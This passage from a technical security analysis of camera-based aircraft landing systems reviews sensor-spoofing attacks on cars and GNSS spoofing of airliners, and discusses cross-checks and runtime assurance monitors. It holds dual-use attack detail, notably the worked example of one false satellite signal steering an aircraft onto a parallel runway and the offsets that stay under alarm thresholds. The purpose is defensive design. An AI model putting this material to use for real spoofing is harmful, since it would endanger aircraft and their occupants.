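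In their review of sensor attacks, Zhang and colleagues treat dominance as a general condition for an error to get through fusion. For example, false GPS signals displace a fused position only where GPS outweighs the other sources. Zhang and colleagues draw each attack as a graph in which the error must pass through fusion, tracking and planning before it causes physical harm. They built the graphs by expert judgement, so the graphs do not give probabilities. The graphs still help readers avoid overinterpreting results such as those of Cheng and colleagues, because a low detection score in some frames need not lead to a collision.

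### What the 2026 results add

The attacks so far either changed one sensor's data or used one object to fool both. An attacker could also send each sensor a separate false signal, with the two signals agreeing. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) simulated this by inserting a picture of a car or pedestrian into each recorded image and a matching cluster of points into the LiDAR data. They report that the attack succeeded in 342 of 400 scenes, or 85.5%. The inserted data represented an attacker projecting infrared light to create a false object for the camera while injecting matching points into the LiDAR data, but they did not build the equipment to do this.

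The result does not show that the attack fools fusion. Khan and Hasan used PointPillars, which normally takes only LiDAR points and which Hallyburton and colleagues list as a LiDAR-only algorithm. Khan and Hasan describe a pipeline that attaches image features to each LiDAR point before detection, which would give the camera some influence, but they report no test with the false LiDAR points alone. If PointPillars accepted those points about 85% of the time with an unaltered image, the camera half of the attack contributed nothing. To settle this, they would need to run the same scenes on a detector known to use both sensors, with only the image changed, with only the LiDAR data changed, and with both changed. Until then, the 85% figure mainly shows that a realistic cluster of points can fool a LiDAR detector, which earlier work had already found.

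*SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), by the same two researchers and a colleague, reviews 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars' perception. Only seven of those studies involved attacks on systems that combine sensors, and most of the 48 relied on recorded data or simulation, so it is hard to estimate how often an attack on fusion would succeed on a moving vehicle.

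### Defenses, and who they faced

The table shows the best-measured defenses. For the three LiDAR defenses, it gives the share of frustum attacks that still succeeded.

| Defense | How it works | Result | Did the attacker adapt to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camera–LiDAR fusion | Uses evidence from both sensors | Stops over 95% of careless spoofing on three of four detectors | Yes, and the frustum attack defeats it |
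| CARLO | Rejects an object if many laser pulses pass through it | At least 92% of attacks still succeed | Not specifically |
| SVF | Uses the view from the front to rate each LiDAR point | 90% still succeed | Not specifically |
| ShadowCatcher | Checks the shadow an object casts in the LiDAR data | 58–91% still succeed on four fusion detectors | Not specifically |
| Median smoothing | Smooths the input to disturb fine detail | Cuts the shaped cone's success from 100% to 66% | No |
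| Retraining on attacked examples | Teaches the camera detector to recognise altered objects | Cuts the shaped bench's success to 69% | No |

The frustum attack keeps the camera and LiDAR data consistent with each other, and this was enough to get past most of the LiDAR defenses even though the attack wasn't tuned to any of them. ShadowCatcher detected the most attacks, but it also rejected 64 to 97% of real objects in the same tests, which is too many for use in a car.

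CARLO made a new attack possible. It relies on the assumption that laser pulses cannot pass through a solid car, so adding false points behind a real car may cause CARLO to reject the real car as false. In simulation, this attack worked more than 40% of the time at a distance of 50 m. An aircraft monitor that discards the camera's result when the sensors disagree could have the same weakness, because an attacker could use false satellite signals to make it discard a correct result.

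Of these defenses, LIFE is the closest to an aircraft cross-check because it compares camera and LiDAR detections directly. Hallyburton and colleagues did not test LIFE, but they argued that it would miss the frustum attack because it compares the two sensors in the flat image, where they agree. They also noted that LIFE's designers had already named false points close to real objects as a case it could not detect.

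The two defenses against shaped objects helped but were not enough, because the attack still worked two times in three. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have beaten input filters like median smoothing by designing around them, and they left testing against such attacks to future work. Of the 48 studies Khan, Islam and Hasan reviewed, 16 proposed fusion or a similar multi-sensor defense, often without experiments showing that it would stop the attack in question.

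### What carries over to aircraft

A camera on an airliner also has difficulty measuring distance during approach, as the large protection levels along the approach path show. The aviation equivalent of the frustum attack would be a false satellite position further back along the same 3-degree path. In the running example, moving the satellite position 100 m back along the path shifts each predicted runway corner by no more than about 5 pixels, while moving it 100 m sideways shifts the near corners by 367 pixels. A camera is therefore much better at checking a satellite receiver for sideways errors than for errors along the path.

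A false distance can directly cause a car to crash, because the car needs the distance to the vehicle ahead to time its braking. An aircraft, however, steers mainly by its sideways offset and its angle above or below the path, and an error along the path changes neither. It could still cause the aircraft to miscalculate where the threshold is.

Hiding an object also affects a landing aircraft differently from a car. When a car's sensors miss an obstacle, the software treats the road as clear and the car keeps going. A landing system loses its guidance if it misses the runway, and the database shows that a runway should be there. The attack interrupts the approach without giving the autopilot a false position. The car results apply more closely to a system that must also detect vehicles or other aircraft on the runway, because no database lists those.

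Other differences make the published attacks harder to copy:

- Few airliners carry LiDAR, so neither LiDAR spoofing nor objects shaped to evade it have a direct target.
- An airliner's inertial unit drifts much more slowly than a typical car's, so the filter's prediction stays accurate for longer when another source fails. This gives a spoofer fewer chances of the kind that *Drift with Devil* describes.
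- Surveyors have measured the runway's corners, whereas a car's software has to recognise objects whose exact size and position nobody has recorded.
- The distances are hundreds of times greater. The road patch that Cheng and colleagues used lay 7 m from the car.

A patch on the ground covers very little of the image until the aircraft is close. In the running example, a patch 2.5 m long and lying flat covers only half a pixel of image height from 2 km away, and it would have to be about 250 m long to cover 50 pixels. From 200 m away, the 2.5 m patch still covers only about 5 pixels. Fine patterns on the ground are therefore unlikely to affect the camera until the last few seconds. Distance does not protect against large changes to the runway's outline, or against patterns on the lens or in the image data, which are unaffected by distance.

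### Learned fusion and independent comparison

How far the car results apply also depends on how an aircraft combines its sensors. Cheng and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues studied networks that mix data from both sensors before producing an answer. The main landing systems discussed so far first calculate a position from the camera, then compare or blend it with other positions. An attack that moves the camera's position by Δ changes its difference from a reference position by exactly Δ, because the attack can't alter the reference. A designer can therefore use the size of Δ and the accuracy of the two sources to calculate whether the alarm will sound. Designers have no comparable calculation for a learned mixture. The attacks on learned fusion are a strong reason not to feed satellite or inertial data into the vision network, but they do not suggest that a separate comparison would fail.

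That distinction could matter if designers start using learned fusion for landing. C2Land, for example, carried both a visible-light and an infrared camera. If a network mixed the two images, a pattern visible to one camera could change the combined result, as happened with camera and LiDAR. If the system detected the runway separately in each image, it could at least check whether the two detections agreed.

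Keeping the outputs separate is not enough alone. According to Khan, Islam and Hasan, cars that do this commonly pair a LiDAR detection with a camera detection if the two overlap in the image. That rule tests direction but not distance, so false points inside the frustum satisfy it. Cheng and colleagues suggest that Apollo also failed because it gives LiDAR results more weight than camera results. A system that settles disagreements by always preferring one sensor offers no protection when that sensor is attacked. Raising an alarm avoids this problem, but Cheng and colleagues point out that it leaves open which sensor to trust.

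For an aircraft, the comparison has to cover each direction in which a false position would be dangerous. A localizer can't confirm height, and a glide slope can't confirm distance along the path. The two sources also need to fail for different reasons. Cao and colleagues could fool a camera and a LiDAR with one cone because both sensors observed the same object and both used neural networks to recognise it. Paint on a runway doesn't affect a satellite receiver, so an attacker who wants the camera and the receiver to agree on a false position has to deceive each one separately and match the errors.

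## Finding attacks that corrupt several sensors at once

An attacker has to deceive the camera and the satellite receiver separately only if the two are independent. If the software uses the satellite position to decide where in the image to look for the runway, one false satellite signal can affect both. A common-mode attack is an attack, or a coordinated set of attacks, that corrupts several supposedly independent sources at once. A designer can find many of the ways such an attack could work on paper, by tracing which data each result depends on.

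### Tracing every input to its source

The procedure has five steps:

1. List every input to each position estimate and each check, including inputs that only start, aim, time or calibrate it.
2. Trace each input back to something physical, such as a radio signal, light from the runway, a force on a sensor or a surveyor's measurement.
3. Mark every physical source that feeds more than one result.
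4. Calculate how far an error in each shared source moves each result.
5. Find the smallest sets of sources that an attacker would have to control for a false position to pass every check. (Fault-tree analysts call these minimal cut sets.)

The table covers the first three steps for an illustrative landing system. Real designs will differ.

| Result | Satellite signals | Runway scene | Gyroscopes and accelerometers | Stored data | Other |
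|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | Search area, runway choice, image time | Corners | Orientation | Corner coordinates | |
| Satellite position | Ranges | | | Threshold coordinates | |
| Blended inertial position | Corrections | | Motion | Threshold coordinates | |
| Predicted runway outline | Position, time | | Orientation | Corner coordinates | |
| Localizer comparison | | | | Distance to the antenna | ILS beam |
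| Radar altimeter comparison | Position for the terrain lookup | | Roll and pitch | Terrain height | Radio echo |
| Barometric comparison | | | | Runway elevation | Air pressure |

Satellite signals contribute to five of the seven results, and stored data contributes to all seven. The table doesn't show how much each input matters, which is why the fourth step is necessary. For example, a 10 m error in the stored distance to the localizer antenna changes the predicted reading by about 0.2%, while a 10 m sideways error in the stored corners moves the camera position by 10 m.

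Suppose an error of size s in source j moves the camera position by a times s and the reference position by b times s. The gap that a monitor measures between the two is then

$$d = \sum_j (a_j - b_j)\,s_j$$

If a source shifts both of the results being compared by the same amount, the comparison doesn't show its error, however large. This happens when a monitor compares the satellite position with an inertial position that a filter corrects using satellite data. Once the filter has settled, a false 10 m offset in the satellite data shifts both positions by 10 m, and the gap between them is zero.

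An inertial heading error of 0.3 degrees can shift the camera's position estimate about 12 m to one side. The outline test that compares the shifts of the near and far corners misses this because it cancels heading errors. A residual test that treats the heading as exact would detect it, as would a direct comparison with the satellite position. The designer therefore has to check which tests still work when a shared input, such as heading, is wrong.

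Time is another shared input. If a false satellite signal shifts the timestamps on the images by half a second but not those on the inertial data, the camera position is wrong by 35 m along the approach. In a turn of 1 degree per second, the predicted outline is also off by 64 pixels. The error cancels if every unit follows the same false clock, so a false time does the most harm when only some units follow it.

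The camera and the reference it is checked against can share a data network as well as a measurement. Ghazanfari and colleagues list an attacker who moves between units through the aircraft's data network as one of the threats to flight management systems. Such an attacker could alter the camera's output and the reference together, without spoofing any sensor.

### How a spoofed position can confirm the wrong runway

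Suppose the aircraft is 6 km from the threshold, on the centreline of its intended runway, and an identical parallel runway lies 400 m to the left. To save computing time, the software searches only the part of the image within 200 pixels of where it expects the runway. A spoofer has gradually moved the aircraft's satellite-navigation position 400 m to the right.

From that false position, the software predicts that the intended runway will appear 490 pixels left of its true position in the image, exactly where the parallel runway appears. The search area contains the parallel runway and excludes the intended one. The detector correctly finds a runway there, but the solver pairs its corners with the intended runway's coordinates and places the aircraft 400 m right of the centreline. The camera position now matches the satellite position, as does a blended inertial position that has followed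 the satellites. The detected outline also matches the prediction, and the residual is small. An autopilot would steer left and line up with the parallel runway.

This attack needs one false signal and no change to the runway. The camera worked correctly, but its agreement with the satellite position is weak evidence that the position is right, because the software accepts only runways close to where the satellite position puts them. The limit is 200 pixels, which corresponds to about 163 m at 6 km.

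Searching the whole image would expose the deception. The image would show a runway straight ahead, where the database and the false position predict none, and no runway another 490 pixels to the left, where they predict the parallel one. A genuine localizer would also reveal the error, because its needle would be centred, whereas an aircraft 400 m to one side should get a full-scale deflection. Even for a barely compliant Category I localizer, the alarm threshold at this distance would be about 135 m.

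### One false signal in many systems

False GNSS data already corrupts other systems on airliners, though these cases don't involve cameras. *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference and Signal Manipulation*, a bulletin from IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots, warns that such data can mislead flight management and inertial systems or override more robust sensors. EASA lists shifted clocks, false terrain warnings and deviations in blended inertial positions among the symptoms of spoofing.

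IATA, the airlines' trade association, gives a fuller list in its *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026). The last column below adds what each effect could mean for a camera monitor.

| Function | Effects that IATA lists | Consequence for checking a camera |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Degraded position, loss of satellite landing guidance | The reference for the runway outline is false or missing |
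| Terrain warning | False "pull up" calls, missing calls, shifted terrain display | A monitor may look up terrain height in the wrong place |
| Position broadcast to controllers (ADS-B) | Lost or false position reports | A controller may see the same false position as the crew |
| Runway alerting | Loss of overrun prevention and runway awareness tools | A separate warning about the wrong runway may be lost |
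| Data link and satellite communication | Loss of both | Visibility reports and runway changes may not arrive |

ADS-B broadcasts the aircraft's own satellite-derived position, so a controller who uses ADS-B alone cannot independently confirm that position. Radar provides a separate check.

False terrain warnings can change how crews fly the aircraft. In 2024 EASA described pilots who had reacted to false "pull up" warnings with steep, uncoordinated climbs. Ron Hay, the president of the pilots' federation, told ABC 17 News that crews might lose trust in safety systems as they become desensitized to such warnings. A camera monitor that uses satellite positions would add another alarm with the same cause, which crews might learn to ignore.

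IATA uses data recorded by aircraft to calculate how often they lose GPS. The rate rose from 28.1 losses per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 56.1 in 2024, and the provisional figure for 2025 is 57.1. IATA is still developing a measure of spoofing, and the available counts are rougher. According to RNTF's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), a navigation advocacy group's summary of Aviation Week reporting, EASA counted about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach. The summary also quotes an estimate that the true number is 50 times higher, which would be about 300,000 a year.

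That is close to the 900 spoofing reports a day worldwide that the FAA gave in June 2025, according to FlightSafety's *GNSS Interference*. But OPSGROUP's *400% increase in GPS Spoofing; Workgroup established* (2024) had already reported about 900 affected flights a day for the second quarter of 2024. The figures may come partly from the same data, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

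These counts are also a poor measure of precise attacks. EASA identified 43 affected regions of airspace in the week to November 25, 2026. Its method detects jamming from aircraft that report poor position quality, and possible spoofing from physically impossible movements. A false signal that moved an airliner smoothly 10 m sideways would show up in neither measure. Most spoofing that crews notice is much cruder. The aircraft's position on the map jumps by miles, and a working camera would expose the error immediately.

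A designer also can't assume that someone on the ground will notice the interference and warn the aircraft. In September 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) that the FAA had identified spoofing and jamming as threats but had not completed the assessments needed to address them. The FAA had finished formal risk assessments for only one of the eight radio-dependent systems that GAO reviewed, according to Ryan's *GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps* (2026). It also had no defined way to detect every such threat in real time, so it could investigate incidents only after someone reported them. FAA officials told GAO that budget constraints were a key reason, according to GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (2026).

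GAO also found weak authentication in the text messages that controllers and pilots exchange, and gave fraudulent clearance cancellations as an example. This matters for the dependency table because a landing system may take its intended runway from such a message. A forged message could in principle lead the software to choose the wrong runway even if every sensor worked correctly. The Department of Transportation accepted all nine of GAO's recommendations on the FAA's behalf.

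### Separate attacks that agree

If the designer removes the shared inputs, an attacker has to deceive several systems separately and make their errors match. For example, a camera and a satellite receiver that are wrong by the same 10 m would outvote a correct localizer.

Such an attack makes three kinds of demand:

- **Access.** Visual deception requires changing the runway scene or reaching the camera's data. A false ILS signal has to come from a transmitter near the airport, and a false satellite signal has to overpower the real ones at the aircraft's antenna.
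- **Timing.** The satellite deception has to begin early and grow slowly enough to pass the inertial checks, and all the false positions have to be in place when the camera first finds the runway.
- **Consistency.** The false positions have to agree with each other and keep agreeing as the aircraft moves. A false runway fixed to the ground does this automatically, but a radio signal has to account for the aircraft's motion.

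There are good reasons to think that attacking several sensors at once is too demanding. Each sensor takes different skills to deceive, and a mistake with any of them can set off an alarm. A painted false runway would also affect every other aircraft that lands there, and airport staff inspect the surface. The inertial monitor that Tanıl and colleagues simulated, which relied on very precise satellite measurements, could expose a spoofer whose tracking was off by more than 4 mm. The published experiments described so far tested the parts of such an attack separately, and none combined false satellite, ILS and visual information against one aircraft. Sathaye and colleagues deceived ILS receivers in a shielded setting and an autopilot in a simulator, while most of the work on cameras used cars, drones or recorded images.

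In the opposite case, an attacker exploits how loose the checks are. If the camera is wrong by 10 m to the right and the alarm threshold is 5.5 m, the false satellite position can be anywhere from 4.5 to 15.5 m to the right without setting off the alarm. The attacker can also ignore any reference too coarse to detect a 10 m error, such as a localizer that barely meets the Category I standard.

The smallest set of sources that an attacker must deceive therefore depends on the design and on the size of the error.

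| Design | False offset | Sources to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Search area and inertial position both follow the satellites | 400 m, onto a parallel runway | Satellites |
| Whole-image search, separate inertial solution | 10 m | Satellites and runway scene |
| The same, with a barely compliant Category I localizer | 10 m | Satellites and runway scene |
| The same, with a localizer accurate to 1 m | 10 m | Satellites, runway scene and localizer |

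(The separate inertial solution in the last three rows has drifted too far to expose 10 m.)

The cost of equipment offers only limited protection. RNTF's *Outstanding Podcast* (2026) cites a 2018 paper in which researchers spoofed all GNSS signals at once with a device built from $400 of ordinary parts. GPS, Galileo and other constellations therefore shouldn't be counted as independent sources. One transmitter can also affect a wide area, perhaps without anyone intending harm. In 2022, interference near Denver airport disrupted aircraft, air traffic control and other systems. GAO describes it as an attack, but NBAA (2026), the US business aviation association, attributes it only to an unauthorized transmitter.

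Creating three precisely matched false positions looks too hard for most attackers, particularly against a busy airport. The single-signal attack on a shared search area is much more plausible, and the designer can prevent it by changing the software, so fixing such dependencies should come first.

### Attacks timed for fog or an outage

An attacker can also wait until a reference is unavailable. Suppose fog affects 5 approaches in 100 and the ILS is out of service on 1 in 100. If the two are unrelated, they coincide on 1 approach in 2,000. But an attacker who reads the weather forecast and the notices to pilots can choose a day when both are expected.

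Different attacks suit different conditions. Fog hides a painted false runway as well as the real one, so it suits attempts to spoof the radio aids or stop landings altogether. Clear weather with the ILS off suits visual deception, because the camera works and the aircraft has one fewer reference to check it against.

A fatal accident in New Mexico on May 14, 2026 shows how outages can overlap, although nobody was attacking the aircraft. A Beech C90, a twin-engine King Air serving as an air ambulance, was flying at night from Roswell to Ruidoso while the military was jamming GPS nearby. Ryan's *NTSB* (2026) gives the timeline from the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report. At midnight a controller told the crew that they were 1,000 feet above their assigned altitude. The pilot answered that the aircraft had lost GPS and needed a heading. The crew switched their planned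 approach from satellite guidance to ILS, and a controller asked the military to stop jamming. Three other aircraft also lost GPS.

Eight minutes later, about 31 miles from the airport, the crew reported seeing Ruidoso, and the controller cleared them for a visual approach. The controllers then let the military resume jamming, according to ABC News' *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (2026). The aircraft hit a mountainside at about 9,950 feet, killing both pilots and two flight nurses.

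Aviation Week's *GPS Spoofing And Jamming* (2026) connects the accident with wider concerns about GPS. However, investigators had not determined a probable cause by late September and expect to publish a final report in 2027. John Cox, a retired airline pilot, told the Associated Press that losing GPS should not by itself cause the loss of an aircraft. The jamming removed satellite guidance without giving the crew a false position, so the accident is not evidence about spoofing.

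The outages clearly overlapped, whatever the cause was. The airport's automated weather system was out of service, and neither of the runway's two published instrument approaches was permitted without a local altimeter setting. The crew's briefing material included notices about the weather system and the possible loss of GPS. The two problems were unrelated, but together they left the crew with far fewer options than either would have alone. Multiplying the probabilities of such outages gives a small number, but that number understates the risk on a night when the notices already list both.

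### Making the sources more independent

*GPS Spoofing Crew Guidance* advises crews to learn the difference between standalone and hybrid inertial systems, because only hybrid systems blend in satellite data. A false satellite signal can't affect a standalone system, but that system's position estimate drifts. With a drift of 0.5 m/s, a false position shift of 400 m stays at least 4.4 standard deviations above the expected error for only about 3 minutes, and a shift of 10 m does so for less than 5 seconds.

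Extra copies of the inertial navigation solution, which can expose a drifting camera position, also work here if each copy stops using satellite corrections at a different time. A copy cut off 5 minutes ago, with an expected error of about 8 m, could easily reveal a false position shift of 400 m but not one of 10 m. The copies cut off most recently are the most accurate, but they are useless if the spoofing began before the cutoff. A slow attack therefore forces the monitor to rely on older copies, which have drifted more.

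**Authenticated signals.** A suitable receiver can use data in Galileo's open service to check that a navigation message came from Galileo. This stops an attacker from inventing a message, but not from receiving genuine signals and rebroadcasting them. The aircraft's receiver would then calculate the position of the attacker's receiving antenna, because it would interpret a delay common to all the satellites as an error in its own clock. IATA lists standards for airborne receivers that use several constellations and frequencies as still in development, so airliners will not have this protection soon.

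**Directional antennas.** A controlled reception pattern antenna (CRPA) with n elements can combine their signals to cancel interference from up to n − 1 chosen directions. This suits aircraft because genuine signals come from above, while most spoofers are on the ground. The aircraft has to correct for bank, though, because at 20 degrees of bank a transmitter on the horizon appears 20 degrees above the antenna's plane on the side of the lowered wing. The antenna would also give less protection against a transmitter flying above the aircraft.

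RNTF reports that Graham Warwick of Aviation Week criticised how long aviation takes to approve new equipment, because aircraft remain exposed to the threat in the meantime. RNTF cites these antennas as a low-risk improvement that airliners still lack. It is an advocacy group for better navigation, so it may underestimate the costs, but its point about delay is sound.

**Physically different references.** It is hard to falsify air pressure, inertial forces, radar echoes and light all with one device. Ground-based radio aids are more like satellite navigation, since most also lack authentication, but they use different frequencies and much stronger signals. The FAA (2026) is expanding its network of distance measuring equipment and keeping its radars as backups for periods when GPS is unavailable. EASA likewise advises air traffic management and air navigation service providers to keep ILS,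 distance measuring equipment and VOR beacons running. Distance measuring equipment is typically accurate only to a couple of hundred metres, so it could expose a position error of several miles but not one of 10 m. A mix of references protects only against errors that are in a direction the references measure and large enough for them to detect.

In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers often take more than 30 minutes to recover from interference. An aircraft might therefore regain its satellite position during the approach, with little time to check whether it is genuine. The software can compare a returning source with the others but keep it out of guidance until it agrees with a reference it couldn't have influenced. If the only such reference is the inertial copy from 5 minutes earlier, agreement rules out errors of more than about 33 m but can't rule out a 10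 m error.

Banning every late switch would defeat the purpose of a reserve camera. A compromise is to allow a late switch only to a source that agreed with the main solution until that solution was lost. If the satellite signals were genuine and accurate until then, jamming them could no longer give control to a camera with a 10 m error.

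## Deciding what the aircraft does when the checks disagree

An alarm on final approach leaves only seconds to choose what guides the aircraft next, so designers must make most of that choice in advance. The usual framework is runtime assurance, in which a trusted monitor watches a less trusted function during operation and can take control away from it.

### The parts of the system

*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces runtime assurance to the Simplex architecture of 1998, which let engineers upgrade control software while it was running. Simplex pairs a high-performance controller that engineers can't fully verify with a simple one that they can. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, from 2001, gives the rule for switching between them. The high-performance controller stays in charge while the simple one could still stabilise the system, and otherwise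 the simple one takes over. A US Air Force Research Laboratory study called this approach "run time assurance" in 2013, and ASTM published the first edition of the F3269 standard in 2017.

The current edition is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). Its authors wrote it mainly for uncrewed aircraft but expect parts of it to suit crewed ones. It divides the system as follows:

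- The complex function is whatever the designer can't certify by normal methods, such as a learned vision system.
- The input manager checks incoming data before the trusted parts use them.
- The safety monitor looks for misbehaviour and selects which function's output to use.
- The switch passes on exactly one output at a time.
- The recovery function is the fallback, such as ILS guidance or an automatic go-around.

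The monitor acts at a trigger threshold inside the outer bounds of safe behaviour. If the aircraft crosses the outer bounds, the whole system has failed, so the margin between the two must leave enough time to detect the problem, switch and recover.

US Air Force F-16s already use this structure. When an automatic system predicts an imminent collision with the ground, it takes over from the pilot, flies an escape manoeuvre and then hands control back. The pilot fills the role of the complex function. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls runtime assurance the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers, but notes that the F-16 system contains no machine learning. The system's record is good evidence for automatic recovery manoeuvres but provides little evidence about monitoring a neural network.

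### What the structure guarantees

The guarantee holds only where the designer can show that both a monitor and a fallback work. ASTM writes this coverage as

$$D_{\mathrm{RTA}} = \Big(\bigcup_i D_{\mathrm{RF},i}\Big) \cap \Big(\bigcup_j D_{\mathrm{M},j}\Big)$$

where each D_RF is the set of conditions in which one recovery function can keep the aircraft safe, and each D_M is the set in which one monitor can detect misbehaviour. Inside the overlap, the aircraft stays within bounds however badly the network performs, and nobody has to understand why the network failed. The trusted parts have to meet the assurance level that the network's job would normally demand.

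If jamming leaves only a barely compliant Category I localizer, for example, no monitor can detect the false 10 m offset. The aircraft is then outside the coverage, where the standard forbids using the system. A designer who considers only random faults would define a larger coverage and keep the camera in use, because random faults usually leave a residual.

In the standard, "assured" means that there is enough evidence of rigorous development, so data from a certified satellite receiver could qualify even while the receiver is tracking a false signal. The input manager must still check that all data is consistent with known models of behaviour, but a false position that drifts slowly enough passes that check.

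Some newer designs adjust the commands of the complex function instead of replacing it. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes one such method, control barrier functions, on the VISTA F-16 research jet. These filter the commands to keep the aircraft's estimated state within limits, so a 10 m error in the estimate shifts the limits by 10 m.

### A taxiing aircraft with a badly trained network

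*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration by Collins Aerospace for the Assured Autonomy program of DARPA, the US defense research agency. According to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, the demonstration used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. A neural network estimated the aircraft's position relative to the taxiway or runway centreline from camera images, and the aircraft steered by that estimate. Four monitors ran alongside the network.

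| Monitor | Method | When the system used it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up GPS velocity to estimate the sideways error | By preference |
| Computer vision | Finds the painted centreline by conventional edge and pattern detection | When GPS was missing or less accurate |
| Inertial | Adds up measured acceleration | When neither of the others was available |
| Network confidence | Tests whether the image resembles the training data | To allow recovery after a temporary intervention |

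A selector chose the position monitor with the most confident estimate. A contingency manager then commanded normal speed, slow or halt, depending on the aircraft's current sideways error and its predicted error by the time it stopped. Slowing down gave the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, and avoided some unnecessary stops on the runway. It also shortened the stopping distance, since halving the speed cuts the braking distance to about a quarter. The team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs that both components met those specifications.

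To provoke failures, the team used networks with deliberately poor training. One was trained only on morning images and run at 4 p.m., and another was trained only on afternoon images and run at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Cofer presents individual runs, not failure rates, so they are evidence only that the chain from detection to braking works when a known defect triggers it.

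An attacker could cause more harm than a badly trained network could. The computer-vision monitor's estimate resets the position in the GPS monitor, and the better of those two estimates gives the inertial monitor its starting point. If someone painted a false centreline and the vision monitor accepted it, the error could spread to all three monitors. The proofs would still hold, because the selector would be handling the false data as specified.

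A taxiing aircraft can also stop, which an aircraft in flight can't do. The closest equivalent for an airliner on approach is a go-around, but the aircraft still has to land somewhere afterwards. Ancel (2024) describes NASA tests with small uncrewed aircraft in which onboard software detected hazards and commanded manoeuvres to avoid them.

### Monitors built for runway detectors

EASA's guidance on machine learning calls for monitoring a model's inputs, its outputs and its internal representation of the situation, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) summarises it. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort the available monitors by what they look for:

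- An operational design domain (ODD) monitor checks whether the system is operating in the conditions its designers intended.
- An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor checks whether the image resembles the training data.
- An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor examines the network's internal values or its output for signs that the answer is wrong.

Simple versions of three monitors were tested on a small runway detector, using 2,212 synthetic images that each showed one runway. The ODD monitor used the aircraft's position and attitude to check whether it was inside a standard approach cone. The OOD monitor measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy and edge content. The OMS monitor compared values from the network's last internal layer with those recorded during correct detections.

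The detector got 20.2% of the images wrong under a strict standard that required 70% overlap with the true runway. The percentages below follow from the published results.

| Monitors | Wrong results rejected | Correct results rejected | Share of accepted results that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
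| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors rejected about half of the errors, but Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems. The last column shows that on these images the ODD and OOD monitors barely beat random rejection, which would leave 20.2% of the accepted results wrong. However, they were simple by design, and a box with low overlap is not always dangerous.

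The OOD monitor reacted much more strongly to damaged images. In the heaviest artificial fog, it rejected 96% of the wrong results and 94% of the correct ones, which is reasonable in thick fog. But with medium frosted-glass blur, it rejected only 16% of the wrong results.

None of these tests involved an attack. Dario and colleagues list adversarial images among the errors that OMS monitors should catch, but a coherent false runway would probably get past all three monitors. The aircraft would be inside the approach cone, a clean painted runway has ordinary brightness and edges, and the network may respond to it much as it does to a real one. The comparison with other sensors is therefore still necessary.

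The ODD monitor also gives an attacker a way to stop the aircraft from using a working camera. The approach cone extends 4 degrees to either side, which is 140 m at 2 km. If the monitor gets the aircraft's position from satellites, a spoofer who shifts that position sideways by more than 140 m at that distance makes the monitor reject every image.

### How much time an alarm leaves

The aircraft in the running example descends at 3.7 m/s, so it has about 16 seconds left from a height of 60 m. ICAO allows satellite guidance for a Category I approach 6 seconds to raise an alert. In those 6 seconds, the aircraft travels 420 m and descends 22 m.

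The lowest point of the go-around is then

$$h_{\mathrm{low}} = h_0 - w\,(t_{\mathrm{alert}} + t_{\mathrm{react}}) - h_{\mathrm{sink}}$$

where h₀ is the height at which the error begins, w is the descent rate, and h_sink is the height lost before the aircraft starts to climb. Suppose the crew needs 3 seconds to react and the aircraft sinks another 15 m (illustrative figures). An error that begins at 60 m leads to a lowest point of about 12 m. If it begins below 48 m, the wheels may touch the ground before the climb starts. With an automatic go-around that needs 1 second to detect the error and 1 second to respond, that limit drops to 22 m.

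In the six seconds before the alert, the autopilot could also move the aircraft sideways by nearly the full false offset, since an autopilot limited to 5 degrees of bank can move it 10 m in 6.8 seconds. In the taxiing demonstration, the aircraft was judged partly by where it would come to rest. A landing monitor could similarly predict the aircraft's position at the lowest point of a go-around and raise the alarm while that position is still safe.

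### Choosing an action at each height

The right response depends on the aircraft's height and on whether the system can identify which source is wrong. The heights below are illustrative, and the times are how long the aircraft has before it reaches the runway threshold.

| Height and time left | The other sources agree that the camera is wrong | Nobody can tell which source is wrong |
|---|---|---|
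| Above 300 m, over 82 s | Exclude the camera, continue on the ILS or satellites, tell the crew | Tell the crew and prepare an approach that uses neither disputed source |
| 300 to 60 m, 82 to 16 s | The same, if the remaining guidance is adequate for the weather; if not, go around | Continue only if the crew can see the runway |
| 60 to 15 m, 16 to 4 s | Continue by eye or on guidance approved to this height; if neither is possible, go around | Land by eye with the runway in clear view; if not, go around |
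| Below 15 m, under 4 s | The same | Land by eye; without a view, go around and accept that the wheels may touch |
| On the runway | Brake and hold the runway direction with the inertial unit | The same |

Before excluding the camera and continuing on the ILS, the software should confirm the ILS with an independent source, such as a sufficiently accurate satellite position. Many aircraft land on the ILS without a camera today, but the disagreement is also evidence against the ILS, since a ground transmitter could be sending a false signal. If no independent source confirms the ILS, the case belongs in the right-hand column.

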